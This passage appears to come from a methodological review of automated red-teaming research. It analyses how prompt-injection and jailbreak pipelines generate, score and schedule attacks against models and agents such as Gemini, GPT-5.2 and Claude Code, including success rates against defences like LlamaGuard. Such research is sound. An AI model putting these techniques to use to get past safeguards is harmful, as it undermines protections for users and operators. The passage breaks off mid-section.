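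Choosing at random among the generator's candidates would make a cleaner test. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), which compares transformations written by language models with ones found by brute force, proposes a similar control. It suggests evaluating a random subset of the brute-force candidates without the usual selection step, but did not run that test either. In one of its settings, brute-force search had the highest average score on the quick test used for selection and the lowest average after longer training, so a selector can also do worse than random choice.

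A milder test of the generator was also possible. On a sample of 80 problems, Zheng tried a simple program that changes one number at a time across a huge range and deliberately approaches the incompressible limit. Its 90th percentile was 19.4, compared with 6.7 for evolutionary search and 125.1 for CloakFEM, so part of CloakFEM's advantage came from a little knowledge of where solvers struggle. The advantage also depended on the size of the edits. When Zheng kept most numbers between half and twice their original values, CloakFEM's median fell to 1.04, barely above the 1.02 for evolutionary search under the same limits. Much of the generator's contribution may be choosing large edits that still produce a solvable problem.

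Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agents that Matter* that removing parts of a system can be a poor way to decide which part to improve. They studied teams of AI agents doing tasks such as coding and office work, looking for the one agent in each team whose prompt was most worth optimising. Choosing that agent by the effect of removing each one led to an average success rate of 44.2%, compared with 48.0% when they chose it by the effect of giving each one an optimised prompt. Removal tends to single out agents that the team can't function without, such as a coordinator, even if they already do their job well.

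The equivalent for CloakFEM would be to give the generator a stronger model, then the selector, and compare the gains. Zheng compared GPT with DeepSeek but changed the model in all three agents at once. We also can't calculate an oracle score from the published results, because the pipeline never runs the candidates that the Selection Agent rejects.

### How generation and selection depend on each other

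Fully testing how two components interact requires four versions of the pipeline: one with both, two with only one of them, and one with neither. Zheng did not run the version with neither, but the other three are enough to show that the effects overlap.

If the two losses were independent, removing both components would divide the full pipeline's 4.91 by 4.0 and then by 1.8, giving about 0.68, which is impossible because the score can't fall below 1. Adding the Selection Agent multiplied the geometric mean by 1.8 when the generator had its knowledge. Without that knowledge, the selector can have multiplied the mean by at most 1.24, since the result with the selector was 1.24 and the result without it must be at least 1. By the same reasoning, the generator's knowledge multiplied the mean by 4.0 with the selector and by at most 2.7 without it.

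Each stage therefore contributed more when the other worked well. This is expected when one step follows another, because a selector can't add much if every candidate is poor. It also means that CloakFEM's success can't be split into fixed percentages for generation and selection.

Components of an AI system don't always interact this strongly. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a question-answering agent, including tool use, memory and planning. Adding up the separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in average scores for a small Llama model. Including a term for every pair of additions fitted the data slightly better but predicted held-out combinations less well. However, the separate effects did not carry over to a larger Llama model. Adding a self-review step to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised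 the larger model's by the same amount, though each comparison came from a single run. An ablation of CloakFEM with a different model might likewise produce a different ranking of its stages.

### What the cap of 40 leaves out

The cap counts only solver runs. In Zheng's main experiment, the GPT version made a median of 124 model requests per problem and used about 469,000 input tokens. Removing the Selection Agent eliminates some of those requests, so versions with the same cap had different overall budgets.

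*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of accounting can create much of a method's apparent advantage. One candidate from an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as one written from scratch. When both approaches had the same number of tokens and the researchers had removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolutionary search won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. A cap on solver runs is still reasonable if runs are scarce, as when a service limits an attacker to 40 submissions. If runs are plentiful, the version without a selector should be allowed to use the tokens it saves on more runs.

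The 30-minute limit on each search also cut many searches short. The full pipeline completed all 40 runs on only 249 of the 444 problems, and the altered versions did so on 249 to 313. Finding a slow problem leaves less time for further attempts, so the limit probably held back the more successful versions most. In a separate experiment with 100 runs and a longer time limit, the median rose from 2.05 after 40 runs to 2.42, and the 90th percentile from 125.89 to 150.93.

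### From extra cost to success or failure

The scoring carries over most directly to attacks that increase an AI agent's resource use. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes attacks through an agent's tools that multiplied its token use by up to 658 while often leaving the final answer correct. The comparison is weaker for a prompt injection that either works or fails. An edit that raises a solver's work by 20% indicates which kind of change CloakFEM should pursue, but a failed injection may not. CloakFEM's selector bases its estimates on graded results, and its generator reads the same history, so both would have less information if most results were zeros. The ablation can't show which would be affected more.

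Converting the graded scores to successes and failures can also change which version looks best. If success meant an amplification of at least 1.8, the version with one edit per move would succeed on at least half the problems and the full pipeline on no more than half, because their medians were 1.87 and 1.74. If success meant more than 100, the full pipeline would succeed more often. The difference between the medians may be noise, but a modest threshold would still hide most of the benefit of extra candidates and careful selection, which helped CloakFEM mainly at the extreme end of the scale.

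## Gemini and TrajRed: ranking candidates when success is all or nothing

A search that uses a yes-or-no judge to score injections lacks the graded results that guided CloakFEM. If twelve injections aimed at the email assistant all produce an ordinary summary, the judge gives each a zero, and the selector has no basis in the scores for choosing which one to refine.

Repeating the runs helps only a little. An injection that works 4% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 25 runs in a row and a 13% chance of failing 50, so even 50 runs can't reliably distinguish it from one that never works.

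All-zero results also leave a trained attacker with nothing to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, set out the arithmetic for a common type of reinforcement learning, in which the attacker writes K candidates for the same task and learns by comparing their rewards. If all K fail, or all K succeed, there is no difference to learn from. When each candidate succeeds with probability s, the chance of getting both outcomes in one group is

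1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight candidates per group, 83% of groups are useful when the success rate is 20%, but fewer than 1% are when it is 0.1%. Yin and colleagues tried two existing training methods directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and both began and ended at a 0% success rate. Their remedy was to train against weaker targets first. The alternative is to keep the same target and find a score that distinguishes between failures.

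### Four attack generators from Google DeepMind

Shi and colleagues built four attack generators for the email scenario, each of which handled this problem differently. They split the 2,000 synthetic prompts for each scenario into training, validation and test sets, so the search and the final test used different conversations. They ran the target 25 to 50 times at each step of a search. Each method produced fewer than 20 "triggers", their word for the injected text, and they reported the success rate of the best one on 500 test examples.

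Their actor-critic attack ranks triggers by their probability of success. An attacker model suggests a trigger, the evaluator gets the probability of success from the target, and the attacker model uses it to revise the trigger. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the forbidden function call (or adding their logarithms, which is easier to compute) gives the chance that the target would have written that call, even if it actually wrote a harmless summary. Two triggers that fail can therefore get very different scores, such as one in a million and one in a thousand.

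The beam search attack uses the same kind of score with a much cruder generator, so it relies almost entirely on selection. It starts with a plain request to email the secret to the attacker and adds random tokens to the end. The search keeps the tokens if they raise the probability of success and otherwise removes them and tries others.

Both methods need grey-box access to the model's probabilities, which most attackers don't have for commercial models. For their version of TAP, Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the text the target writes. They scored that text by the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the function call the attacker wanted (the edit distance).

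Edit distance gives a failed attempt partial credit for similar spelling, which may have little to do with how close the attack came to succeeding. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to send the secret "P123" to "eve". A call that sends the secret to "bob" is three character replacements from the target, while a call that sends the word "none" to "eve" is four away. It isn't obvious that the first attack is more promising. If the agent writes a summary instead of calling a tool, the distance depends mostly on the summary's length and wording. The score is probably most useful once an agent has started to make roughly the right call.

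Linear generation, the remaining method, mostly avoids the ranking problem because it writes many variants of triggers that have already succeeded. It doesn't need to identify the most promising failure, but it does need some successes to start from.

### What the attacks achieved on Gemini

Google published results for actor-critic, beam search and TAP in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that family of models. The table shows the percentage of 500 held-out scenarios in which the best trigger stole the secret, here a passport number. The rates for the 1.5 models follow from the changes Google reported.

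| Target | Actor-critic | Beam search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.2 | 99.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 52.0 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0 | 67.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 4.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4 | 63.8 | 30.8 |

Actor-critic and beam search both score candidates by their probability of success but generate them differently, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of generation. They did about equally well against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against 2.5 Flash, actor-critic, which writes persuasive sentences, succeeded about ten times as often as beam search, which adds random tokens. A good score was evidently not enough against Flash, probably because few of the random strings improved the attack.

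TAP had the least information about its failures, but it was the strongest of the three against 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. This doesn't show that edit distance is a better score than probability, because TAP also writes different attacks, with more role-play and invented scenarios. Google attributes TAP's success on 2.0 Flash to a more capable model being easier to draw into them. To compare the scores, an evaluator would have to rank the same pool of candidates by both.

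Google concludes that 2.5 Pro is less resilient than 2.5 Flash. Two of the three attacks support this, but TAP alone would have suggested the opposite. Both models resisted all three attacks better than their 1.5 predecessors, which Google attributes to training on injection attacks.

Later tests of Gemini models used different attacks and benchmarks, so their results don't continue the trend in the table. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacker built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 developed attacks against GPT-5.1, and the researchers then tried them on other models. The indirect injections succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4% against GPT-5.2 and 35.9% against GPT-5.4.

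Gemini 3.6 Flash did better in tests by Yin and colleagues. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases, neither a standard template nor an untrained attacker succeeded against it. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded with 6.6% of its injections, and its coverage at ten was 21.8%. Those figures may understate Gemini's vulnerability, because the attacker had never been trained against a Gemini model. After further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the same attacker's coverage at ten on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

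### Asking a model which failure came closer

A black-box attacker can also use another model to compare failed attacks. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) does this with a method called AutoInject. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes endings for a direct instruction to the agent, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether each ending is more likely to work than the best one so far. The reward combines the probability GPT-4o-mini gives to the new ending, whether the attack succeeded and, where the attacker can find out, whether the agent also finished the user's task. The weight on the comparison changes during training so that it helps early on without outweighing real successes later.

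AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, using up to 260 evaluations for each pair of user task and attacker goal. The best fixed template succeeded on 23.6%. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded on 11.5% and the best template on 1.6%. Some of AutoInject's advantage over templates comes from searching, since a fixed template doesn't adapt to the target. AutoInject also beat GCG and TAP at equivalent query budgets, but these methods differ in more than how they score failures.

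The comparison is weak because GPT-4o-mini is shown the two attacks, the attacker's goal and the user's task, but not what the target did, so it can only predict which text sounds more effective. Its choice counts towards the total reward, so an ending can become the new "best so far" without being any more effective against the target. If no real success occurs to correct this, the search could use up its budget learning to produce endings that GPT-4o-mini favours.

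Observing the target avoids this. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) gives the example of a system with an input filter in front of the model. If a request that the filter blocks gets the same score as one that the model refuses after it passes the filter, the attacker never learns that it got past the filter. Agents provide even more detail to observe, because they usually have to make several tool calls to complete a harmful task.

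### TrajRed: scoring the path the agent took

TrajRed, a method that Zhu and Yang introduced in August 2026 in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, turns that trail into a score. For each attacker goal, the evaluator supplies a reference path, an ordered list of tool calls that would achieve it. The progress score is

progress = M / K

where K is the number of calls on the reference path and M is how many of them the agent made in order, counting from the first. Other calls may come in between. In one banking case, the agent has to look up the user's scheduled payments and then make two transfers to the attacker. An agent that only looks up the payments scores 1/3, and one that also makes a single transfer scores 2/3.

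TrajRed uses the score to train its generator, Qwen3.5-9B, which rewrites six standard injection templates to suit each task. Zhu and Yang had the untrained generator write ten versions of every template for each of 559 training pairs from AgentDojo. Testing them all against the target, Qwen3-4B, would take about 33,500 runs. They compared the scores of versions written from the same template for the same task and goal. If two scores differed by at least 0.1, the higher-scoring version became the preferred example and the other the rejected one, which gave 16,143 preference pairs.

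TrajRed trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the rejected text, relative to a frozen copy of itself. Standard DPO weights every pair equally, but TrajRed multiplies each pair's contribution to training by the gap between its two progress scores. A pair in which one attack succeeded and the other made no progress therefore counts for more than a pair in which one attack got a single step further than the other.

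TrajRed therefore selects among candidates only before the final test, when it decides which examples the generator should imitate. Zhu and Yang ran the trained generator with all six templates on 141 new pairs and averaged the results over AgentDojo's four applications. They also tested several simpler versions.

| Method | Attack success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed template | 21.3% | 33.7% |
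| RL-Hammer | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| AdvAgent | 34.9% | 41.9% |
| Untrained TrajRed generator | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Generator trained to imitate successes | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| DPO, success-or-failure pairs | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| DPO, progress pairs without weights | below 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Full TrajRed | 41.8% | 46.6% |

RL-Hammer, the terminal-reward comparison, rewards its attacker only when the whole attack succeeds. TrajRed's success rate was two and a half times as high, but much of the difference must come from something other than the progress score, because even TrajRed's untrained generator beat RL-Hammer. TrajRed starts from templates known to work, whereas RL-Hammer writes injections freely. TrajRed's generator also receives the reference path, so it can tell the agent which tools to use and in what order, though a real adversary might not know the tools that well.

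The DPO rows isolate the effect of the progress score better. Training on plain successes and failures raised the success rate by 9.0 points over the untrained generator, and weighted progress pairs added another 4.8, so most of the improvement came from yes-or-no results. This target was weak enough that the untrained generator succeeded 28% of the time. A progress score should matter more when successes are scarce, but these experiments don't cover that case.

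The averages also give each application equal weight, although Slack has 16 test pairs and the workspace application has 82. TrajRed did best on Slack, at 77.1% against 58.3% for AdvAgent, which steers its injections towards particular tool calls. The two were closer on the workspace tasks, at 16.9% and 15.0%. If every test pair counted equally, TrajRed's overall lead over AdvAgent would shrink from 6.9 points to about 4. One of the fixed templates beat TrajRed in banking, 31.0% to 29.3%.

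### Near misses that never succeed

Without the weights, a generator trained on progress produced attacks that got further along the path but succeeded less often than those from a generator trained on success alone. Zhu and Yang suggest that small differences in progress add noise when they count as much as large ones. Another possibility is that the generator learned to get the agent started because the score rewarded that.

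A Slack case shows that a high score can be misleading. The attacker wants the agent to collect the messages from every channel and post them to an outside website. The reference path has six calls: one to list the channels, four to read them and one to post the messages. A fixed template got the agent through the first five, for a score of 0.833, but nothing reached the website. The user had asked the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages. An agent would normally list and read the channels to do that, so it may have earned the whole 0.833 by doing the user's task and ignoring the injection.

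Accidental progress probably affects other cases too. The bluntest template never succeeded in any application, yet its average progress on Slack was 24.0%. Zhu and Yang take such results as a sign of risk that a success rate misses. They also found that progress tended to be higher when the user's task and the attack required the same tools (a correlation of about 0.2), while the success rate was almost unrelated to this overlap. Running each task without an injection would show how much progress the agent makes by accident.

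The training pairs partly protect TrajRed from this error, because both attacks in a pair target the same task and usually get the same accidental credit. But an injection that makes the agent immediately abandon the user's task could lose that credit and rank below one that the agent ignored.

The weights don't fully solve the problem of near misses either. On a six-call path, a near miss paired with an attack that did nothing gets a weight of 5/6. A success paired with that near miss gets only 1/6, so the last step, which does the harm, counts a fifth as much as the first five steps combined. Weighting probably helped because it gave the most influence to pairs in which one attack finished the path and the other never started. A separate bonus for success would correct the imbalance more directly.

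Progress can also stay high when success falls. When Zhu and Yang replaced the target with Gemma-3-12B, TrajRed's success rate dropped from 41.8% to 29.3%, while average progress fell only from 46.6% to 45.2%. They point out that a lower success rate may reflect an agent that struggles with complicated tool use. If so, some near misses happen because the agent isn't competent enough to complete the injected task, and rewriting the injection may not turn them into successes.

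The progress score can also underrate attacks that succeed. In the travel application, RL-Hammer had a success rate of 19.0% but average progress of 11.9%, which is possible only if some attacks reached the goal without completing the reference path. Because TrajRed builds its pairs from progress alone, it could reject a successful attack in favour of a failed one that followed the reference path more closely.

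Multiplying partial scores instead of adding them can discourage near misses. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains attackers against chat models, multiplies the judge's relevance score by its combined score for harm and detail, so a detailed answer to the wrong question scores zero. A similar multiplier keeps the attacker from drifting to easier goals. For an injection, though, multiplying the progress score by whether the secret reached the attacker would again give every failed attempt a zero, which the progress score was meant to avoid.

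A safer rule is to rank every success above every failure and use progress only to order the failures. An evaluator can test whether that order is useful by having the attacker rewrite high-progress and low-progress failures from the same tasks, with the same number of attempts for each, and counting how many rewrites succeed. If both groups succeed equally often, the pipeline could randomly choose which failures to refine and do just as well.

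## Attack libraries: choosing what to try under a fixed budget

In most of the pipelines described so far, the attacker writes new candidates while the selector chooses among old ones, so it is hard to tell which stage produced an improvement. This is easier with an attack library, a fixed set of known methods for turning a harmful request into a candidate attack. One method might recast the request as fiction, for example, and another might encode it. Because the set is fixed, differences in results come almost entirely from which methods the pipeline tries and in what order.

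### Thirty attacks and five tries

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this problem with 30 published jailbreaks that an earlier project, Jailbreak Foundry, had turned into runnable code. For each harmful request, a scheduler ranks all 30, and the pipeline tries them in that order until one works or it has made five attempts. The targets are chat models, and an attack succeeds if it gets a harmful reply. None of these attacks makes an agent misuse a tool, so the percentages below don't show how often agents would fail.

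The scheduler's objective is to find the ranking rule π that maximises

Pr[s(q, aₖ, v, D) = 1 for at least one k ≤ K]

where q is the request, aₖ is the attack in position k, v is the target model, D is any defence around it, and s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. K is the number of tries, here five. This is coverage at k with the candidates in a chosen order instead of a random one.

The five attacks with the best average records are not always the best five to try. If they all work on the same requests, trying more than one adds nothing, and a weaker attack that works on different requests would be a better second choice.

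The study compares four policies:

- ASR Sort ranks attacks by their past success rates on 50 requests from an older benchmark, AdvBench. The order is the same for every new request.
- LLM-guided Sort gives GPT-4o those rates, a description of the target and a summary of how each attack works, then asks for a ranking that suits the request. The instructions put the fit between attack, request and target first, and ask for different kinds of attack near the top.
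- Thompson sampling starts from the past rates and updates them as results come in.
- LLM-guided Online starts from GPT-4o's ranking and moves attacks up or down according to their results so far.

The last two policies learn only between requests. They fix the whole order before the first attempt, so a failure on that attempt doesn't change what the pipeline tries second.

### How Thompson sampling updates the ranking

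Thompson sampling is a standard method for "bandit" problems, named after the slot machines once nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines and must work out which pays best while playing them. For each attack, the scheduler keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α + β). The starting values are

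α = κp + ε and β = κ(1 − p) + ε

where p is the past success rate, κ is the prior strength and ε is a smoothing constant. The study sets κ to 5 and ε to 1.

An attack with a past success rate of 0.6 therefore starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. If it fails on the next request, β rises by one, which gives Beta(4, 4) and a mean of 0.50. A success would instead give Beta(5, 3) and a mean of 0.63. Attacks that the pipeline didn't try keep their old values.

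The scheduler ranks the attacks for a request by drawing one random value from each attack's distribution and sorting by those values, so attacks with weaker records occasionally go first. An attack with a past success rate of 0.4 starts at Beta(3, 4), and its draw beats that of the attack with a 0.6 rate about 28% of the time. These early tries help correct an old ranking that is wrong, but they waste attempts if it is still accurate.

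The past rate came from 50 requests, but the prior strength of 5 gives it only about as much weight as five new results. New results can therefore quickly outweigh it if it is outdated.

LLM-guided Online responds to feedback more slowly. It gives the first attack in GPT-4o's ranking 30 points and the last one 1 point, then adds log((1 + successes)/(1 + failures)). Neighbouring places are one point apart, and with natural logarithms, an attack that failed on 100 requests in a row would lose only about 4.6 points. Feedback can reorder the top of the list, but an attack that GPT-4o consistently ranks near the bottom will probably never be tried.

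### Results by target and defence

The study tested the policies on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that the pipeline broke within one, three and five tries, rounded to whole numbers.

| Target | ASR Sort | LLM-guided Sort | Thompson sampling | LLM-guided Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 98 / 99 | 92 / 99 / 99 | 86 / 98 / 99 | 92 / 99 / 99 |
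| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 84 / 90 | 59 / 85 / 90 | 50 / 80 / 87 | 55 / 84 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 69 / 77 | 39 / 74 / 79 | 43 / 69 / 78 | 44 / 74 / 80 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 50 / 62 | 31 / 66 / 67 | 25 / 52 / 62 | 39 / 66 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 41 / 51 | 27 / 45 / 54 | 26 / 44 / 55 | 28 / 51 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 / 19 | 5 / 24 / 28 | 5 / 18 / 25 | 14 / 33 / 35 |

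When the target had no defence, it was hard to improve on ranking attacks by their past success rates. On GPT-5.2, guidance from GPT-4o raised the results from 36, 69 and 77% to 39, 74 and 79%, a difference of two to five requests. Thompson sampling did worse than the fixed order on the first try against DeepSeek and Gemma, probably because it used attempts to explore when the old ranking was already good.

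Guidance also uses many tokens. On undefended GPT-5.2, ranking with GPT-4o took about 11,900 tokens per request, compared with about 3,400 for the attacks themselves, although roughly 90% of the ranking prompt came from a cache, which lowers the price. Thompson sampling needs no extra model calls, and on that target it beat LLM-guided Sort on the first try but fell behind by the third.

### When old rankings go stale

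The defences weakened some attacks more than others. Backtranslation infers the underlying request from the model's reply, SmoothLLM tests slightly altered copies of the prompt, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The attack with the best past record interleaves a harmful request with a harmless one word by word. Under LlamaGuard, it dropped out of the top ten, and the attack that had ranked seventh became the most effective.

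Adding LlamaGuard reduced ASR Sort's success rate within five tries from 77% to 19%. LLM-guided Online reached 35% with the same 30 attacks, so poor ordering lowered ASR Sort's rate by at least 16 percentage points. Most of the drop can't be confidently attributed to ordering, because LlamaGuard may have blocked every attack on many requests.

With Backtranslation, ASR Sort mainly needed more tries to succeed. LLM-guided Sort beat it by 19 points on the first try but by only five after five tries. GPT-4o's prompt described the target model but not the defence, so LLM-guided Sort's advantage can't have come from knowing what the defence would block. ASR Sort tries the same attack first on every request, so one bad choice there is enough to ruin its first-try result.

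Gains from feedback also depend on the order in which requests arrive. Under LlamaGuard, Thompson sampling's success rate within five tries varied by seven points across five request orders, about as much as its average lead over ASR Sort.

The researchers also removed the past rates altogether. On undefended GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling still broke 64% of requests within five tries, compared with 19% for a random order. But the random baseline is unreliable. On DeepSeek, it broke 15% of requests in one try and 72% in three. If these figures were averages over many random orders, the attacks in each position would succeed equally often, so three tries could break at most 45%. The figures evidently come from one order, or a few, in which a strong attack happened to come second or third.

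In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested learning without past success rates on a larger scale. They used 9,036 requests to teach bandit algorithms which of 70 jailbreaks worked best on each of 15 open-weight models. On new requests, with one try each, Thompson sampling had a 37% higher success rate than choosing uniformly at random. It was especially useful on unusual targets such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 49% of the time, while a jailbreak that averaged 73% across the models succeeded only 6% of the time.

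Without the practice runs, the success of algorithms that see only the results of the jailbreaks they try dropped significantly. Seeing more results during practice helped little. In a test on new subject areas, an algorithm that saw the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every practice request averaged 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for Thompson sampling.

### Memory in agent red-teaming

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to attacks on agents. It gives an attacker model, GPT-4o mini, seven attack tools and up to 20 steps per case. At each step, the attacker either applies a tool to the prompt or sends the prompt to the target. The attacker's memory is a short document, called an attack skill, that recommends which tools to use and when.

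A stronger model writes this document from three kinds of evidence: the success rate of each tool on its own, records of earlier attacks, and labels that credit each success to the last tool used before it. The labels are meant to keep tools from getting credit just because the attacker uses them often. The system keeps a revision only if it scores better on separate validation cases.

Zhang and colleagues removed each kind of evidence in turn and measured the share of 280 Agent Security Bench test cases in which the target carried out the attacker's goal. The target was MiniMax-M2.5 running in Claude Code, a coding agent.

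| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full RedEvoAgent | 93.2% |
| Without each tool's success rate | 76.9% |
| Without records of earlier attacks | 85.0% |
| Without labels for the deciding tool | 87.5% |
| No attack skill | 77.5% |
| FlipAttack alone | 91.8% |
| Original request, no attack | 72.5% |

Past success rates mattered most, as they had for the jailbreaks. When they were removed, the attacker did no better with the document than without it. But always using FlipAttack, a tool that disguises a request by reversing its characters, would have succeeded in 91.8% of cases. The full system beat that rule by only about four cases out of 280, and every version with something removed did worse than the rule. The ablation therefore measures, in large part, how well the attacker learns to use its best tool.

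Selection seems to have helped more on other targets. With the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, RedEvoAgent succeeded on 92.8% of cases and FlipAttack on 81.1%. On AgentHarm, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, RedEvoAgent's average harm score was 74.3 and FlipAttack's was 67.9. RedEvoAgent can query the target several times per case, so extra attempts may explain some of its lead.

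Memory can also preserve a bad choice. On AgentHarm with MiniMax, a fourth revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, so the system accepted it. But the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. The new document favoured using two tools repeatedly over trying each tool once, which worked on the 20 validation cases but not on the more varied test set.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system for chat models, also depended heavily on memory. It used a library of attacks, some of which it had implemented from research papers, and recorded which combinations worked on similar requests. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 0.69 with this memory, 0.43 without it, and 0.12 when attacks were chosen at random. Without memory, it also used 24 queries per request instead of 16.

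A fixed choice could match the adaptive system here too. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best combination of attacks AutoRedTeamer found scored 0.83 when applied to every request, while the whole system scored 0.82. Zhou and colleagues could identify that combination only after the search. The comparison suggests that, on this target, memory was more valuable for finding one good combination than for matching attacks to individual requests.

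### The ceiling set by a fixed library

Reordering the attacks in a library cannot raise its success rate above the share of requests that at least one of them can break. This share is the union of the attacks' successes, and an oracle selector would reach it. Better scheduling can approach it with fewer tries, but breaking any other request requires a new attack. The limit is less strict when a method writes different text each time, because a second run may succeed where the first failed. Chaining methods also gives the library more attacks than the tools it lists.

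In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 rewriting methods once on 920 requests against eight chat models. The best single method for each combination of target and benchmark broke 54.0% of requests overall, and the union of all 16 broke 72.6%. Even weak methods contributed, since on one of the two benchmarks an average of 10.8 methods per target broke at least one request that all the others missed.

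They then limited the search to ten attempts and compared a random order with a bandit rule called UCB. For each category of risk, UCB ranks methods by their average score so far plus a bonus for those tried less often. Unlike the policies in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, it can change the order after every attempt.

Random order succeeded on 63.9% of AdvBench requests and 60.7% of HarmBench requests, while UCB succeeded on 72.0% and 68.1%. Weighted by the number of requests, the averages are about 62.5% and 70.3%, so UCB closed roughly 77% of the gap between random order and the union of all methods. This fraction is approximate because the random figure replays recorded results, while UCB may have made new attempts. Even so, generation was the larger limit, since better ordering could have added only about two more points and 27% of requests had resisted every method.

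The library's limit was clearest on GPT-5.4. A random choice of ten methods out of 16 includes any given method five times in eight, so random order must break at least five-eighths of the requests that any of the 16 methods can break. It broke 10.2% of the AdvBench requests, so the full library could break at most 16.3%. UCB had already reached 13.9%. When Wen and colleagues let their system write new methods, the success rate rose to 62.5%. They also raised the maximum number of tries from 10 to 30, but better ordering and more tries with the 16 old methods could not have produced most of that gain unless repeated runs gave very different results.

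*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* doesn't report the share of requests on which at least one of its 30 attacks succeeds. This figure could probably be calculated, because the paper plots how often all the attacks succeeded on each test request, which must have required running the full library. Without it, readers can't tell whether every attack in the library would fail on the 20% of requests that survived the best policy on GPT-5.2, or whether a sixth try would have succeeded.

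A policy can stop improving before it has broken all the requests that its attack library could break. Under LlamaGuard, ASR Sort broke 19% of requests after three tries and still 19% after five, but a different policy broke 35% using the same library.

Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues don't report a union either. They give success rates for individual attacks, which don't show how far the successes overlap. Shukla and colleagues compare their algorithms with the best single jailbreak, a standard comparison in bandit research. An algorithm could match that jailbreak and still fall well short of the union, which was 18.6 points above the best single method in Wen and colleagues' data. Not knowing the union matters less when a selector is already close to 100%. With five tries per request, the best results in Shukla and colleagues' study averaged 97%, so any selector could gain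 at most three points.

The same attack library can be limited by selection on one target and by generation on another. *Paper2Skill* (2026) turned 30 jailbreak studies into reusable attacks and found average success rates of 90.56% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.25% on GPT-5.5 and 11.44% on Claude Opus 4.8. These are the success rates to expect from choosing attacks at random, so almost any choice works on DeepSeek. On Claude, selection would matter little if the attacks all break the same 11.44% of requests, but a great deal if they break different ones, because together they could then break up to 100%.

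### Techniques outside the library

A target that resists every attack in a library may still be vulnerable to a technique the library lacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) addresses this for prompt injections against agents by using a library of techniques instead of finished attacks. Its taxonomy divides injections into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques by how the text tries to influence the model. For each scenario, an attacker model writes an injection for every sub-technique, then reworks the ones that fail.

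On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, this method broke more than 70% of scenarios and found at least one successful injection for over 90% of the techniques. No other attacker in the comparison succeeded with more than 65% of the techniques. Refining one strong known injection took fewer attempts to succeed but used fewer techniques. That approach might suit an evaluator who wants one working attack, but deciding which defences to build requires trying a wider range of techniques.

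*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a system that starts with an empty strategy library and adds new strategies based on its successful attacks. For each case, a router picks a few strategies using notes on where each has worked, and the attacker gets about ten attempts to adapt them. If a strategy fails repeatedly, the system narrows its notes on where that strategy applies. PIMiner succeeded on 53.3% of AgentDojo test cases against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of only four cases out of 30.

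A larger choice of techniques doesn't ensure that a search will use them well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, Gemini withstood it in 36%. The general attacker had therefore probably used turn injection in too few of its attempts.

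## Self-critique experiments: who diagnoses a failure and who writes the next attack

When an attack fails, a pipeline that rewrites attacks has to work out what went wrong and then write a better version. Most pipelines leave both jobs to the attacker, perhaps with help from a judge's comments. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) called these jobs criticism and proposal and tested separately whether the target agent should do each one. They found the target was good at explaining why an attack had failed but bad at writing the next one.

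### The loop and its three versions

Each search starts with an initial attack and repeats four steps:

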